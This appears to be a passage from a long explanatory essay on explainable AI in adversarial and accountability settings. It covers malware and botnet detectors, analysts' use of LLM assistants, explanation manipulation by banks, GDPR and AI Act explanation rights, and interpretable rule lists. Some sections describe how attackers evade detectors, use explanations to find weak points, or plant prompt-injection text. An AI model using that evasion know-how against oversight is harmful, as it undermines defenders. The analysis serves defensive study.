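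Other kinds of help may take less effort to use. In *Engaging with AI*, written explanations had no significant effect on how well people matched their reliance to the AI's correctness, but displaying the AI's confidence improved it. Displaying confidence helps only if the system is less confident when it is wrong, and an attacker may be able to make it confident in wrong answers. People could also commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. The skin disease study supports this approach, because showing explanations first made people rely on the AI more, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. But the approach requires everyone to do the task themselves, which removes much of the saving that led the organisation to buy the system.

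Even an explanation that takes no effort to check can't help people who choose not to read it. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. They could see an explanation of why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another, which could have revealed whether race or gender had influenced the rating. Participants often chose not to look, especially when their own bonuses depended on the loans being repaid.

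## What do explanations show about a system that attackers are trying to defeat?

Suppose a malware detector has flagged 500 files, and an analyst has checked the explanation for each alert. Every explanation was faithful and gave a good reason, such as a hidden routine that deletes backups. She has excellent grounds for those 500 decisions, but she still doesn't know what the detector will do with the next file if its author is trying to evade it, because he may have written the file to do damage in some other way. The 500 explanations therefore don't establish the third premise of the argument for explanations, which is that what they show about the cases examined also holds for the cases an opponent will produce.

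### From explained cases to an opponent's cases

Let f be the detector and x a malicious file. Let A(x) be the set of all versions of the file that its author could produce and that would still do the harm he wants. An explanation of the alert is a statement about f(x), or at most about inputs close to x. The security team needs to know something much broader:

f(x′) = "malicious" for every x′ in A(x)

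An explained case is one of the many inputs an attacker could submit. Explaining more cases helps less than it would in a cooperative setting, because the attacker needs only one exception and will look for it. Test results have the same weakness. LIME's altered copies of the explained input don't solve the problem either, because they stay close to that input, while an attacker's version may differ from it in many features at once.

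The explanations that analysts read are also a biased sample. They normally come with alerts, so nobody reads one when the detector passes a malicious file. Likewise, a bank that studies its fraud model's explanations of blocked payments learns about the frauds the model caught, but not about the ones it missed, which should worry the bank most.

### Accidental cues in a network attack detector

Explanations are more useful for finding faults already in a model. Nadeem and colleagues demonstrate this in a tutorial for developers who want to detect botnet traffic, the communications of infected machines that an attacker controls. They used CTU-13, a public dataset of about 64.9 million benign connections and 1.5 million malicious ones from virtual machines that researchers had infected with real malware. Twelve features describe each connection, including its start time, its duration, the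 amount of data sent and the port numbers, which identify the programs at each end.

They trained a boosted tree and a single decision tree with only nine nodes. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of malicious connections caught and the share of benign connections passed, so guessing would score 50%. They then explained the boosted tree's output for 100 connections it had classified correctly and 40 it had misclassified.

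SHAP showed that the boosted tree relied heavily on the start time and the source port, and the same two features were visible in the small decision tree. Neither feature should matter. The start time was recorded as a date, so every new connection has a value that was not in the training data. When Nadeem and colleagues moved one benign connection four weeks into the past, the model's prediction changed from 65% likely malicious to 94% likely benign. Operating systems usually assign source ports arbitrarily, but the infected machines in the laboratory had used only a small set of ports.

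| Balanced accuracy | All features | Without start time and source port |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted tree | 86.4% | 74.4% |
| Decision tree | 83.6% | 58.1% |

Nadeem and colleagues call this drop an improvement, because the lost points came from quirks of the dataset. The argument is reasonable, but all four figures come from the same dataset, so they can't show how well any version would work on another network. The discovery matters beyond the tutorial because several recent and fairly popular studies had used the same faulty features. Standard feature selection methods would probably have kept these features, since they predict the labels so well.

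The explanations were less helpful to the developers when they wanted to know why the model had made a particular mistake. For one false alarm, SHAP pointed to a code for the state of the connection and to the number of bytes sent. This meant little until Nadeem and colleagues checked the training data and found that those values occurred almost exclusively in malicious traffic. For one missed attack, the explanation showed that a port used for remote desktop connections had counted strongly towards "benign". A security expert would expect the opposite, since attackers often target that port. The reason was again in the training data, where mostly benign machines had used the port.

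Some explanations were misleading. SHAP and LIME disagreed on 25.5% of the top three features across the 140 connections, and in the false alarm, SHAP ranked the connection's state first while LIME gave it almost no weight. LIME also gave very low weights to all features for nearly every connection. An analyst could easily conclude that similar connections would get the same label, but the low weights indicated that LIME's confidence in the prediction was low for those connections. Anyone can predict what the small decision tree will do with a new connection by following its branches, but Nadeem and colleagues found this nearly impossible with the SHAP and LIME explanations of the boosted tree.

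Removing accidental cues makes a detector better at recognising ordinary attacks, but it doesn't make the remaining features hard to tamper with. For example, the number of bytes sent is a sensible feature, but malware writers have some control over it. Nadeem and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, using explanations to find tamper-resistant features is still an open problem. Their survey suggests that this area gets too little attention, since only 22.3% of the works they reviewed help developers make decisions.

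### Can an explanation measure resistance to attack?

*Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (Melis, Scalas and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations carry some information about an opponent's cases. It started from the idea that a detector is easier to defeat if its decisions depend on a few features, because an attacker then has to change only those. If so, a developer should be able to recognise a fragile detector by attributions that are concentrated on a handful of features instead of spread evenly over many.

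One study compared how evenly a classifier's attributions were spread with how well the classifier withstood attacks as the attacker was allowed to add more features. It covered five kinds of classifier and two large collections of Android apps. Evenness and resistance to attack were strongly correlated when the attributions came from integrated gradients or from multiplying each feature's slope by its value. When the attributions came from the slopes alone, their evenness was not a reliable indicator of resistance.

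A developer could use this correlation to choose between detectors, which the analyst could not do with the 500 explained alerts. But it covers only attacks that add a small number of features to an app, so it gives no assurance against an attacker who rewrites the app from scratch. A developer who can run the attacks can also measure resistance directly.

The same paper describes a way to get a statement that covers every file. Drebin, a well-known detector for Android malware, adds up the weights of the features present in an app, such as the permissions it requests, and flags the app if the total is zero or more. In a hardened version, the designers cap the size of every weight. Suppose no weight is larger than k and a malicious app scores s. Changing m features can then lower the score by at most m × k, so its author needs at least

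s / k

changes to get it through. With s = 3 and k = 0.4, he needs at least eight. This is true of every version he could write, including those that nobody has thought of. It follows from the cap, and the designers would know it without explaining a single decision. It doesn't tell them whether eight changes would take him a month or a minute.

Results from other security tasks make it hard to recommend any one explanation method. In *Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics for Interpretability, Trustworthiness, and Usability*, Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023) tested nine methods on system logs, malware, and images altered to fool a classifier. The methods disagreed widely about which features mattered. In the image task, simple gradients showed a difference between normal and altered inputs, but integrated gradients did not. This is nearly the reverse of what Melis and colleagues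 found for malware. The results don't contradict each other, because the tasks differ, but a developer can't assume that a method that worked for one kind of attack will work for another.

### Explanations that inform the opponent

Explanations that help an analyst understand a detector will also help an attacker who gets hold of them. This is clearest for counterfactuals, which by definition state a change that would have got the file past the detector. Nadeem and colleagues review experiments in which explanations made it easier to copy a model, infer its training data, and find its weak points. They also criticise security papers that provide explanations for analysts and developers in a way that exposes those explanations to attackers.

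The risk that an explanation will help an attacker depends on who needs the explanation. A security team can keep its explanations to itself. But when a bank blocks a payment, the person who asks why may be the customer or a thief using her account. A thief could learn from a specific answer what to avoid, while a customer given a vague one couldn't tell whether the bank had made a mistake. The same problem arises when a detector blocks a harmless program, because whoever wrote it also needs an explanation but is hard to distinguish from someone who wrote a harmful one.

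Withholding explanations may only slow attackers down, because they can also learn about a detector from which of their attempts succeed. Secrecy also keeps out independent researchers, who might have noticed that the detector was relying on the date. Openness seems less risky for a detector whose weights are capped than for one that is safe only while nobody knows how it works. Nadeem and colleagues found little research on explanations designed to reveal less. They add that even explanations that protect the training data could help someone defeat the model.

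An attacker may also be able to influence the explanation. In the experiments that Nadeem and colleagues review, small changes to an input could transform the explanation without changing the prediction, or change the prediction without changing the explanation. A malicious file could therefore get past a detector and leave an explanation that points to harmless features. The fourth premise, that no party with something to gain has shaped the explanation, would then be false even though the security team had been honest.

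### What security analysts do with explanations

Much of the research aims to help people like the malware analyst, but researchers seldom ask them to try the results. Nadeem and colleagues surveyed 75 studies and found that 58% support users in making decisions, while only 14% include a user study. Those user studies had a median of eight participants. Bhusal and colleagues asked security experts to assess existing explanation methods. The experts found them very hard to use and often inconsistent with what they knew about attacks.

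The most likely users of explanations work in a security operations centre, a team that monitors an organisation's network and decides which alerts are real attacks. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (2026) points out that an analyst there may face hundreds or thousands of alerts, so anything that lets her confirm one faster is extremely valuable. It adds that she needs to know how an intruder got in so that she can repair the damage and stop him from coming back. An explanation can help her confirm an alert faster and show her how the intruder got in, even if it provides no assurance about future attacks.

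Field evidence supports the claim about speed. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in the security operations centre of a large university, where two of the researchers worked regular shifts as analysts. They used a language model to build an assistant that collects evidence about an alert and drafts a report. It checks whether an outside address has a bad reputation, finds which machine contacted it, and identifies the machine's owner. A person doing this by hand spends most of the time copying values between systems, and only a little judging whether the alert is a real intrusion.

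During the last four months, other experienced analysts could choose to use the assistant on real alerts. They reused its output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time, based on their own accounts of how long the manual work took. Banstola and colleagues concluded that accuracy alone wasn't enough to persuade analysts to use the assistant, and that being able to verify its output easily mattered most. The researchers therefore had the assistant present its evidence as an analyst would, and later added screenshots of the pages it had looked up.

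These analysts mostly verified evidence about the alert rather than an account of how the language model had reached its conclusion. If the report lists a laptop's contact with a certain address at 14:05, the analyst can check the log, much as people in the maze experiments could follow a marked route.

The study's figures, though, don't measure how many attacks the analysts missed with or without the assistant. Analysts can reuse a report that is wrong. Most alerts are harmless, so an assistant that called alerts benign too readily could still have a high rate of reuse. The researchers couldn't run a controlled experiment without disrupting the centre's work.

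Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers and managers, between January 2025 and April 2026 for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. False alarms have long been the main complaint in this work, but as the interviewees handed more of it to language models, they became more concerned that teams would miss attacks by relying on the models too much.

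Thurner and colleagues had left deliberate attacks on the models out of their list of risks, but participants kept raising them, including prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that a language model treats as an instruction. All the interviewees had experience with language models, so the sample provides little evidence about teams that have avoided them. The interviews also collected opinions and did not measure error rates. Many participants said they would adopt the technology despite their doubts because competition left them few alternatives.

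*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, reaches a similar conclusion to the practitioners. It finds that the evidence doesn't yet support letting AI make security-critical decisions by itself, partly because analysts can recognise threats unlike anything in the system's training data. Several of the studies it covers found that analysts worked more consistently when they had a clear structure for their investigations, an improvement that didn't require explaining a model.

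There is much less public evidence about military and intelligence use. The mostly online studies in DARPA's programme were very different from the work of an intelligence analyst whose opponent is planting false material. Even a perfectly accurate after-action review could make a commander too confident about the next mission if the enemy has studied the last one and changed tactics.

### Limiting what the system may do

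Banstola and colleagues' assistant has a safeguard that doesn't depend on how the language model reasons. The assistant can call only a fixed set of read-only functions. If the model makes a mistake or an attacker misleads it, the team loses some time on a bad investigation, but the assistant can't shut down a server. A misleading report could still persuade an analyst to close a real attack as harmless, so the analyst keeps the final decision.

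A defence system that has to act within seconds needs permission to do more than read data. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) proposes restricting the order of the system's actions. The proposed system uses past data to learn a graph of which network events cause others. A program converts the graph into a list of permitted steps, so that the system can't cut a machine off from the network until it has gathered the required evidence. Two learned policies with opposing roles choose among the permitted steps. One looks for threats, and the other is rewarded for opposing unjustified action. If they disagree too much, or if a combined score for the quality of the evidence and the explanation is too low, a person decides.

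They compared the system with three recent detectors on a public dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| | Attacks detected | Benign cases treated as attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Three comparison detectors | 90.5% to 94.1% | 8.4% to 11.2% |
| Full system | 96.1% | 1.8% |
| Without the causal graph | 95.9% | 59.4% |
| Without the policy that opposes action | 96.3% | 21.2% |

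The restrictions reduced false alarms on this dataset. The benefit in a real network is harder to estimate, because the published figures imply that attacks outnumbered benign cases in the test by nearly six to one. If only one case in 100 were an attack and the system's error rates stayed the same, about 65% of the cases it treated as attacks would be benign. The dataset also dates from 2023, so nobody designed its attacks to defeat this system. Zhang and colleagues say that results on one benchmark don't show that the system is ready for use.

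They also prove a limit on how often the system can take a step that the true causes on the network wouldn't justify. If the probability of such a step is at most ρ each time, the expected number over an investigation of T steps is at most

ρ × T

With ρ = 0.01 and 20 steps, the limit is 0.2 unjustified steps per investigation. Unlike an explanation of one decision, this limit applies to whole investigations, including future ones, as long as ρ is right. But ρ depends on how accurately the system has learned the graph, and an attacker who could corrupt the data or steer the system towards the graph's mistakes would increase ρ. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee for the worst case.

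A second proof shows that adding a check that can block disruptive actions can never increase the number of false alarms that lead to action, because the check can only stop actions the system would otherwise have taken. For the same reason, it can't catch an attack the system has missed, and attackers usually benefit most when defenders do nothing.

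## What is an explanation worth when the party giving it has opposing interests?

When a bank refuses Mr. Smith a loan, it also writes the explanation, which he might then use against the bank. The fourth premise of the argument for explanations is that no party with something to gain has shaped the explanation, but here such a party wrote all of it. The premise therefore depends on whether the bank can shape the explanation in its own favour. If it can, its restraint depends on whether anyone would notice.

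### How much the bank can choose

Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank has a great deal of freedom in choosing its explanation and that outsiders would struggle to show it had misused that freedom. They note that some people want an explanation as grounds for trusting the bank, while others want to use it to contest the refusal or make a better application next year. An explanation has to be true to serve either purpose. If it is false, Mr. Smith might spend a year trying to earn an extra €10,000 that would have made no difference. The bank could even have designed the explanation to give him no grounds for objecting.

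When a bank's complex model refuses an applicant, there is generally no single true reason for the refusal. Even someone who inspected every part of the model couldn't say whether the applicant's income or postcode was decisive without first choosing what to measure. LIME, SHAP and a counterfactual search each measure something different, and all three are reasonable choices.

Even an honest provider can only mention what is in the data. For example, if smoking causes a disease but a model diagnoses it from patients' age and blood pressure alone, an explanation of the diagnosis may cite age. That could be an accurate account of the model, but it would be wrong about what causes the disease.

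A provider who does wish to mislead has four things to work with: the explanation method, the settings of that method, the exact model and the reference data. One review that Bordt and colleagues cite brings 25 existing methods into a single framework, and the choices multiply. To take some invented numbers, if the bank could combine three methods with four settings, five reference groups and three equally accurate models, it would have

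3 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 180

versions of Mr. Smith's explanation. Even if 90% of them gave his postcode as the main reason, 18 wouldn't, and the bank needs only one. It wouldn't have to tamper with any software. It could run some standard programs and keep the result it preferred.

An outsider could object if the bank used a method that ignored the model, but the 18 might all come from reputable methods. She would find it just as hard to object to the model. Bordt and colleagues ask how an examiner could argue that a neural network's design is inappropriate if the network does well in the bank's tests. Yet the design affects which explanations exist. On the breast cancer data, they found that a linear regression had many counterfactuals that changed only one feature, while a random forest with a similarly low error rate had none. A bank that didn't want to offer applicants a simple route to a loan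 could choose a model that has no such counterfactuals.

A regulator could respond by prescribing the method, its settings and the reference group. In the invented example, that would cut the 180 versions to three, one for each model. The bank could still look for a model that gave favourable explanations under the prescribed method. It could also change the model's answers to inputs unlike any real applicant. Many explanation methods query the model on such inputs, and other researchers have shown that changing these answers is enough to manipulate the explanations without affecting any real decision. Bordt and colleagues think a code review could in principle expose a deliberate trick of this kind. It is much less clear how a review could expose a preference for one respectable model over another.

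Their argument is convincing about the bank's freedom, but it doesn't distinguish between giving Mr. Smith a false explanation and misleading him with a selected true one. An explanation can be true without being the only true one. If the bank tells him that another €10,000 of income would have got him the loan, anyone with access to the model can rerun his application to check this. The hundred or more counterfactuals that they found for each applicant in the German Credit data can all be true at once. A duty to tell the truth would therefore stop the bank from inventing a counterfactual, but the bank could still choose which true one to give. It could tell Mr. Smith about his income when an equally true counterfactual about his postcode would have given him grounds for a complaint. Huang and Grote report that Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this kind of selection "explanation hacking". A duty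 to tell the truth is harder to enforce for attributions, because nobody can check a statement like "income contributed 8 points" unless the bank also states the method and the reference group.

The argument also is about what a bank could do and would have reason to do, not how often banks do it. A bank may deal with Mr. Smith only once, but it deals with its regulator for decades, and a fine for a false explanation could cost it more than giving an awkward true one. Banks therefore have a real incentive not to lie, but much less incentive to avoid picking only the true reasons that suit them, because a regulator who compared the letter with the model would find that the letter was true.

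### What an examiner gains by testing the model directly

Bordt and colleagues' second argument is that an examiner who can test explanations doesn't need them. Suppose a regulator sends someone to find out whether the bank's explanations have anything to do with its decisions. She must at least be able to submit invented applications and see the resulting decisions and explanations. With that access, she can test the model directly. If she suspects that it penalises certain postcodes, she can submit 200 applications twice, changing only the postcode. If 30 of the decisions change, the postcode made a difference in 15% of her cases, even if the bank attributed those decisions to income.

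The examiner can also compare groups of people, using data she chose herself. One common standard, demographic parity, requires the bank to approve the same share of applicants in each group. Another, equal opportunity, requires it to approve the same share of the applicants in each group who would repay. She need not wait for an explanation that draws attention to a failure on either standard, since the bank has no reason to choose one.

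If the examiner also had the source code and training data, she could check that the bank's explanation software follows good practice and that nobody has tampered with it. She still couldn't show that the bank's explanation was the correct one, because there is no single correct explanation to compare it with. Bordt and colleagues think she should test the system herself in this case too. They concede that testing could take more staff and money than an examiner has, particularly if a large team built the system, and that extensive documentation might only create an appearance of objectivity.

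One objection is that an examiner has to suspect a problem before she can test for it. A model with 20 features has 190 pairs of features and 1,140 groups of three, and she might not think of the combination that matters. Lapuschkin and colleagues learned about the source tags on the horse photographs from heat maps, after ordinary tests had missed them. But the examiner can run explanation methods herself, and Bordt and colleagues accept that some of her tests may resemble these methods. They care that the examiner, rather than the bank, designs and carries out the tests. Their argument therefore counts against relying on explanations that the bank supplies, but not against the examiner's own use of explanation methods.

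An examiner also can't answer every question about a model by querying it. To apply equal opportunity, the examiner needs to know who would have repaid, and nobody knows this about the people the bank refused. The same paper says that researchers still have to work out what an examiner can establish from queries alone.

The most serious objection is that Mr. Smith, unlike an examiner, normally can't query the model, so his only alternative to a doubtful letter is no information at all. But people without access to the model can't tell whether the bank picked its explanation to suit itself, and those with access don't need to rely on the explanation because they can find out more without it.

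Refused applicants could partly escape the dilemma by pooling their letters and decisions, which Bordt and colleagues mention as a weaker form of access. If Mr. Smith's letter says he would have got the loan with an income of €35,000, and the bank has refused someone with exactly that income who is otherwise just like him, then either the letter was false or the bank changed its model between the two decisions. Such close matches would be rare with 20 features, but a large collection could still show that refusals cluster in certain postcodes, even if no letter mentions postcodes. That wouldn't prove that the model uses them, since incomes also differ between areas, but it would give a regulator a reason to check.

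A test of the whole system also doesn't establish what happened to one applicant. Huang and Grote point out that a person can have a claim of discrimination against a model that performs similarly for different groups. A change of group might also reverse the decision about one person even if the model doesn't harm that group as a whole. An examiner could find equal approval rates for every group and still not have answered Mr. Smith's complaint. She could answer it by rerunning his application, but only if someone brought it to her.

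### A phone contract for €10 a month

European law now gives people in his position a right to an explanation, although courts took some time to establish it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. It mentions an explanation only in a recital, an introductory remark that isn't binding in the way the articles are. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues wrote that the EU's highest court would have to decide what this meant.

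The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025) concerns a customer known as CK. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. When she asked how the company had assessed her, it sent her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". But the information it sent showed that her credit standing was very good. The Vienna court that handled the case saw clear indications that the company had told her something untrue.

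CK could tell something was wrong because the explanation contradicted the refusal. If the company had sent her a plausible reason for a low score, such as her address, she would have had no warning. Her case is a real example of an interested party giving a doubtful explanation, and it suggests why similar cases might rarely come to light.

The Vienna court asked an expert what information CK would need. The expert listed the data that the company had processed about her, the mathematical formula behind the score, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that this information was accurate. The court then asked whether information is "meaningful" only if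 the person can find out whether it is true. It warned that the right would otherwise be useless, since any company could provide incorrect information.

The Court of Justice held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. It can't refuse because the process is complicated. It also can't just hand over an algorithm or describe every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. For a credit profile, the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far a change in her data would have changed the result. If the company's real profile of her differed from the one it had sent, it would have to explain the difference. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the national court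 must still decide the dispute itself.

A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret has to show it to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The Court of Justice held that EU law doesn't allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied customers access if it would compromise a trade secret.

The words "actually applied" make an invented explanation unlawful, but the judgment doesn't adopt the Vienna court's proposed test, which would require that CK be able to verify what she is told. The expert's list would have made the explanation checkable, though most customers would need help to use it. A sentence about what would have changed the result is easy to understand, but a customer can't check it. Customers are entitled to something like that sentence, and if the company claims that the material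 needed to check it is secret, that material goes to a judge or an authority. A judge who has the formula and a year of comparable scores is in much the same position as the examiner Bordt and colleagues describe. But a company that sends a true, carefully chosen counterfactual and doesn't claim secrecy may never face a judge. Data protection authorities can demand the information on their own initiative if they have a reason to look.

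The right also applies mainly to fully automated decisions. If a loan officer approves each refusal before the bank sends it, the bank may argue that the right doesn't apply. Huang and Grote add that Mr. Smith's task would then be harder, because he would also have to find out what the officer did with the model's recommendation.

### The AI Act and American lending law

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires that organisations using a high-risk system be able to interpret its output. This helps a bank that has bought a lending model from someone else, but does little for the bank's customers. Article 86 entitles people like Mr. Smith to ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even if a human took part in it.

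The start dates of these articles now differ. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 13. The date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, which includes credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. Kennedys, in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, noted that the Commission's original proposal changed only the timing of Articles 9 to 15. The Omnibus doesn't postpone Article 86, so it applies from 2 August 2026, the general date still set in *Article 113*.

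Mr. Smith probably can't rely on Article 86 yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the European Union has postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Also, under the Omnibus, if a high-risk system was already in use before the new date, the Act applies to its operator only if the design later changes significantly. Public authorities must bring their systems into line by 2 August 2030 regardless, but private companies have no such deadline. On the plainest reading, a bank that installed its model in 2026 could avoid these duties for as long as it didn't significantly change the design. Courts haven't yet decided whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change.

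In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the specific, principal reasons. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, addressed machine learning in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which says that a lender still has this duty even if its algorithm is too complex for it to identify the reasons. In a later circular, the CFPB told lenders not to pick a reason from its sample form if that reason wasn't accurate.

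The agency has since withdrawn both documents. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the first as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, and the second appears in Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025). The official notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), covered many kinds of guidance. According to *Federal Agency Interpretation*, from the consumer law organisation NCLC, the agency didn't dispute any of the documents' conclusions in the notice. The agency cited a general policy against issuing guidance and said it would consider reinstating some of what it withdrew. Withdrawing guidance doesn't repeal a statute, so lenders must still give applicants their reasons. But lenders no longer have an official statement of what that duty means for a complex model, and applicants' lawyers no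 longer have one to cite.

The phrase "principal reasons" also implies that a decision's reasons have an order of importance. A lender could exploit this by choosing the reference group. For the applicant whose score was 10a + 10b, the main reason depended on that choice, and the lender could defend either letter as an honest report of its calculation.

### Which errors a counterfactual reveals

The European court suggested that a company could tell people how different data would have changed the result, which amounts to recommending a counterfactual explanation. Huang and Grote examine whether such an explanation would help people find errors in decisions about them. In a real case they discuss, Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs, and an algorithm took account of his personality test results. His case led to a discrimination lawsuit. The table compares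 it with their invented cases, including those of Kenji and Aisha.

| What went wrong | Counterfactual that would help | What else the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| An employer's model treated Kenji differently because of his race. | He would have got the job if he were white. | Little or nothing, to demand a review |
| Behm's illness may have lowered his score on a test that had little to do with the job. | He would have got an interview with a better result in the personality test. | Evidence that the illness affected the result and didn't affect his work |
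| A hospital's model predicted chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is vegan, but the usual pattern doesn't fit him. | He would not have been at high risk if he were not vegan. | Medical knowledge about his own condition |
| The bank had the wrong debt ratio for Aisha. | She would have got the mortgage if her ratio had been below a stated level. | Her correct ratio |

Yaojun's case shows how much a person may have to know to use a counterfactual. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue, so the model's pattern is medically reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. If the model is right for 95% of patients, he has to argue that he belongs to the other 5%. The counterfactual gives him a starting point, but he can use it only if he knows why diet is relevant and why his disorder may make him an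 exception.

In every row, the person also has to receive the right counterfactual. An employer could truthfully tell Behm that he would have got the job with a PhD. Huang and Grote think people should be able to contest a decision using any relevant true counterfactual, even if it doesn't describe the smallest change that would have changed the outcome. They reject Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's proposal to prevent explanation hacking by requiring the explanation that best conveys why the model decided as it did. Race might not have been the main reason for rejecting Kenji, but if he would have got the job as a white man with the same record, he has grounds to object. The American rule on principal reasons has the same weakness, because a forbidden reason that ranks tenth may still have changed the outcome.

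Giving people every counterfactual that might help them is expensive. A woman of colour might get the same rejection if she were white, and the same again if she were a man, but an interview if she were a white man. To rule out discrimination, someone has to check the combinations as well as the single changes. With k forbidden features and one alternative for each, the number of checks is

2^k − 1

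which is 3 for two features, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten.

Even a complete set of counterfactuals would miss indirect discrimination by a model that doesn't take race as an input. Changing Mr. Smith's race wouldn't change the decision, but his postcode might carry much of the same information, as Huang and Grote note that ZIP codes do in segregated American areas. An examiner is more likely to notice this by comparing approval rates between groups, though a counterfactual is better at showing that a forbidden feature decided one person's case.

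### Letting applicants ask the questions

Huang and Grote propose that the bank should let applicants query the model themselves. Mr. Smith could submit a limited number of altered applications and see what the model decides for each, instead of receiving one counterfactual that the bank has chosen. Behm could have changed his personality test result in one query and his race in another. The main advantage is that the bank no longer chooses what to reveal. Applicants can also draw on things that only they know, such as the job reports showing that Behm's illness hadn't affected his work.

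Queries have to be limited because people could otherwise use them to reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it. Methods for protecting privacy work only with a fixed number of queries. An applicant therefore has to decide whether to test his most plausible suspicion first or to spread his queries over different kinds of feature. Mr. Smith can find out with a single query whether a particular other postcode would have got him the loan, but testing the 31 combinations of five forbidden features might take more queries than he is allowed.

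Many people also wouldn't know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache who knows everything about her habits but can't say which matters. A good doctor would ask her the right questions. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers with legal and statistical expertise could do the same for applicants, as Vredenburgh had proposed. A case worker who had handled earlier complaints about the same model would know where it tends to go wrong. The bank could also expand the model card, a short document about the model's performance, to show which features matter most on average.

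All this costs money and could expose business secrets. It could also help people game the system, which Huang and Grote expect to be easier for those who are already privileged. They leave open how much cost is tolerable, and they warn against treating counterfactuals as a cheap solution that works by itself. Some critics would rather have independent institutions certify models, much as regulators approve medicines. Huang and Grote reply that this leaves the affected person with nothing to do. Their reply is somewhat persuasive for errors like Aisha's, which certification of the whole system wouldn't catch, but less so for indirect discrimination, which an applicant with a few queries couldn't establish anyway.

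Huang and Grote's proposal is philosophical, and they report no trial of it with real applicants. It deals with selection much better than a duty to tell the truth does, but it still relies on that duty because the bank runs the model that answers the queries. A dishonest bank could connect the query page to an altered copy of the model in which postcodes have no effect. Mr. Smith could test for this by resubmitting his original application, but a careful bank would have made sure that the copy refused it too.

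## Can explanations be made checkable by someone who distrusts their source?

Even if Mr. Smith can choose his own queries, he still has to trust the bank's answers. He needs an explanation that he, or someone acting for him, can check even if the bank is dishonest. Researchers have tried four ways to provide one. An organisation can publish a model that people can read, prove that certain features were enough to determine a decision, or attach a cryptographic proof to each explanation. Outsiders can also collect many explanations and test them against the decisions.

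### Publishing a model that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use inherently interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. Her main reason is that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful. If it reproduced everything the black box computes, the organisation could use the explanation and discard the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and its readers can't tell when. This argument works best against explanations that imitate a whole model, because a single counterfactual can be exactly true without imitating the model.

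Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its maker keeps the calculation secret. Rudin compares it with a list that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
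2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that this list is as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data, with similar rates of both kinds of error. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, who developed CORELS with her, call such lists "approximately as accurate" in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017). Both claims imply that the courts gained little or no accuracy from a secret formula with 130 factors, but not that the list predicts arrests well.

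CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With a penalty of λ = 0.01 per rule, an extra rule has to lower the error rate by at least one percentage point. The program certifies that no other list built from the same conditions does better on the training data. An examiner with the data could check this by rerunning the program, which took less than a minute on the Broward County data. The certificate doesn't cover how the list performs on new cases.

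A short list of factors is also less likely to contain a clerical mistake. Rudin points out that if clerks enter 1% of factors wrongly, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain a mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%, for a form with 130 factors, compared with about 3% for a form with three.

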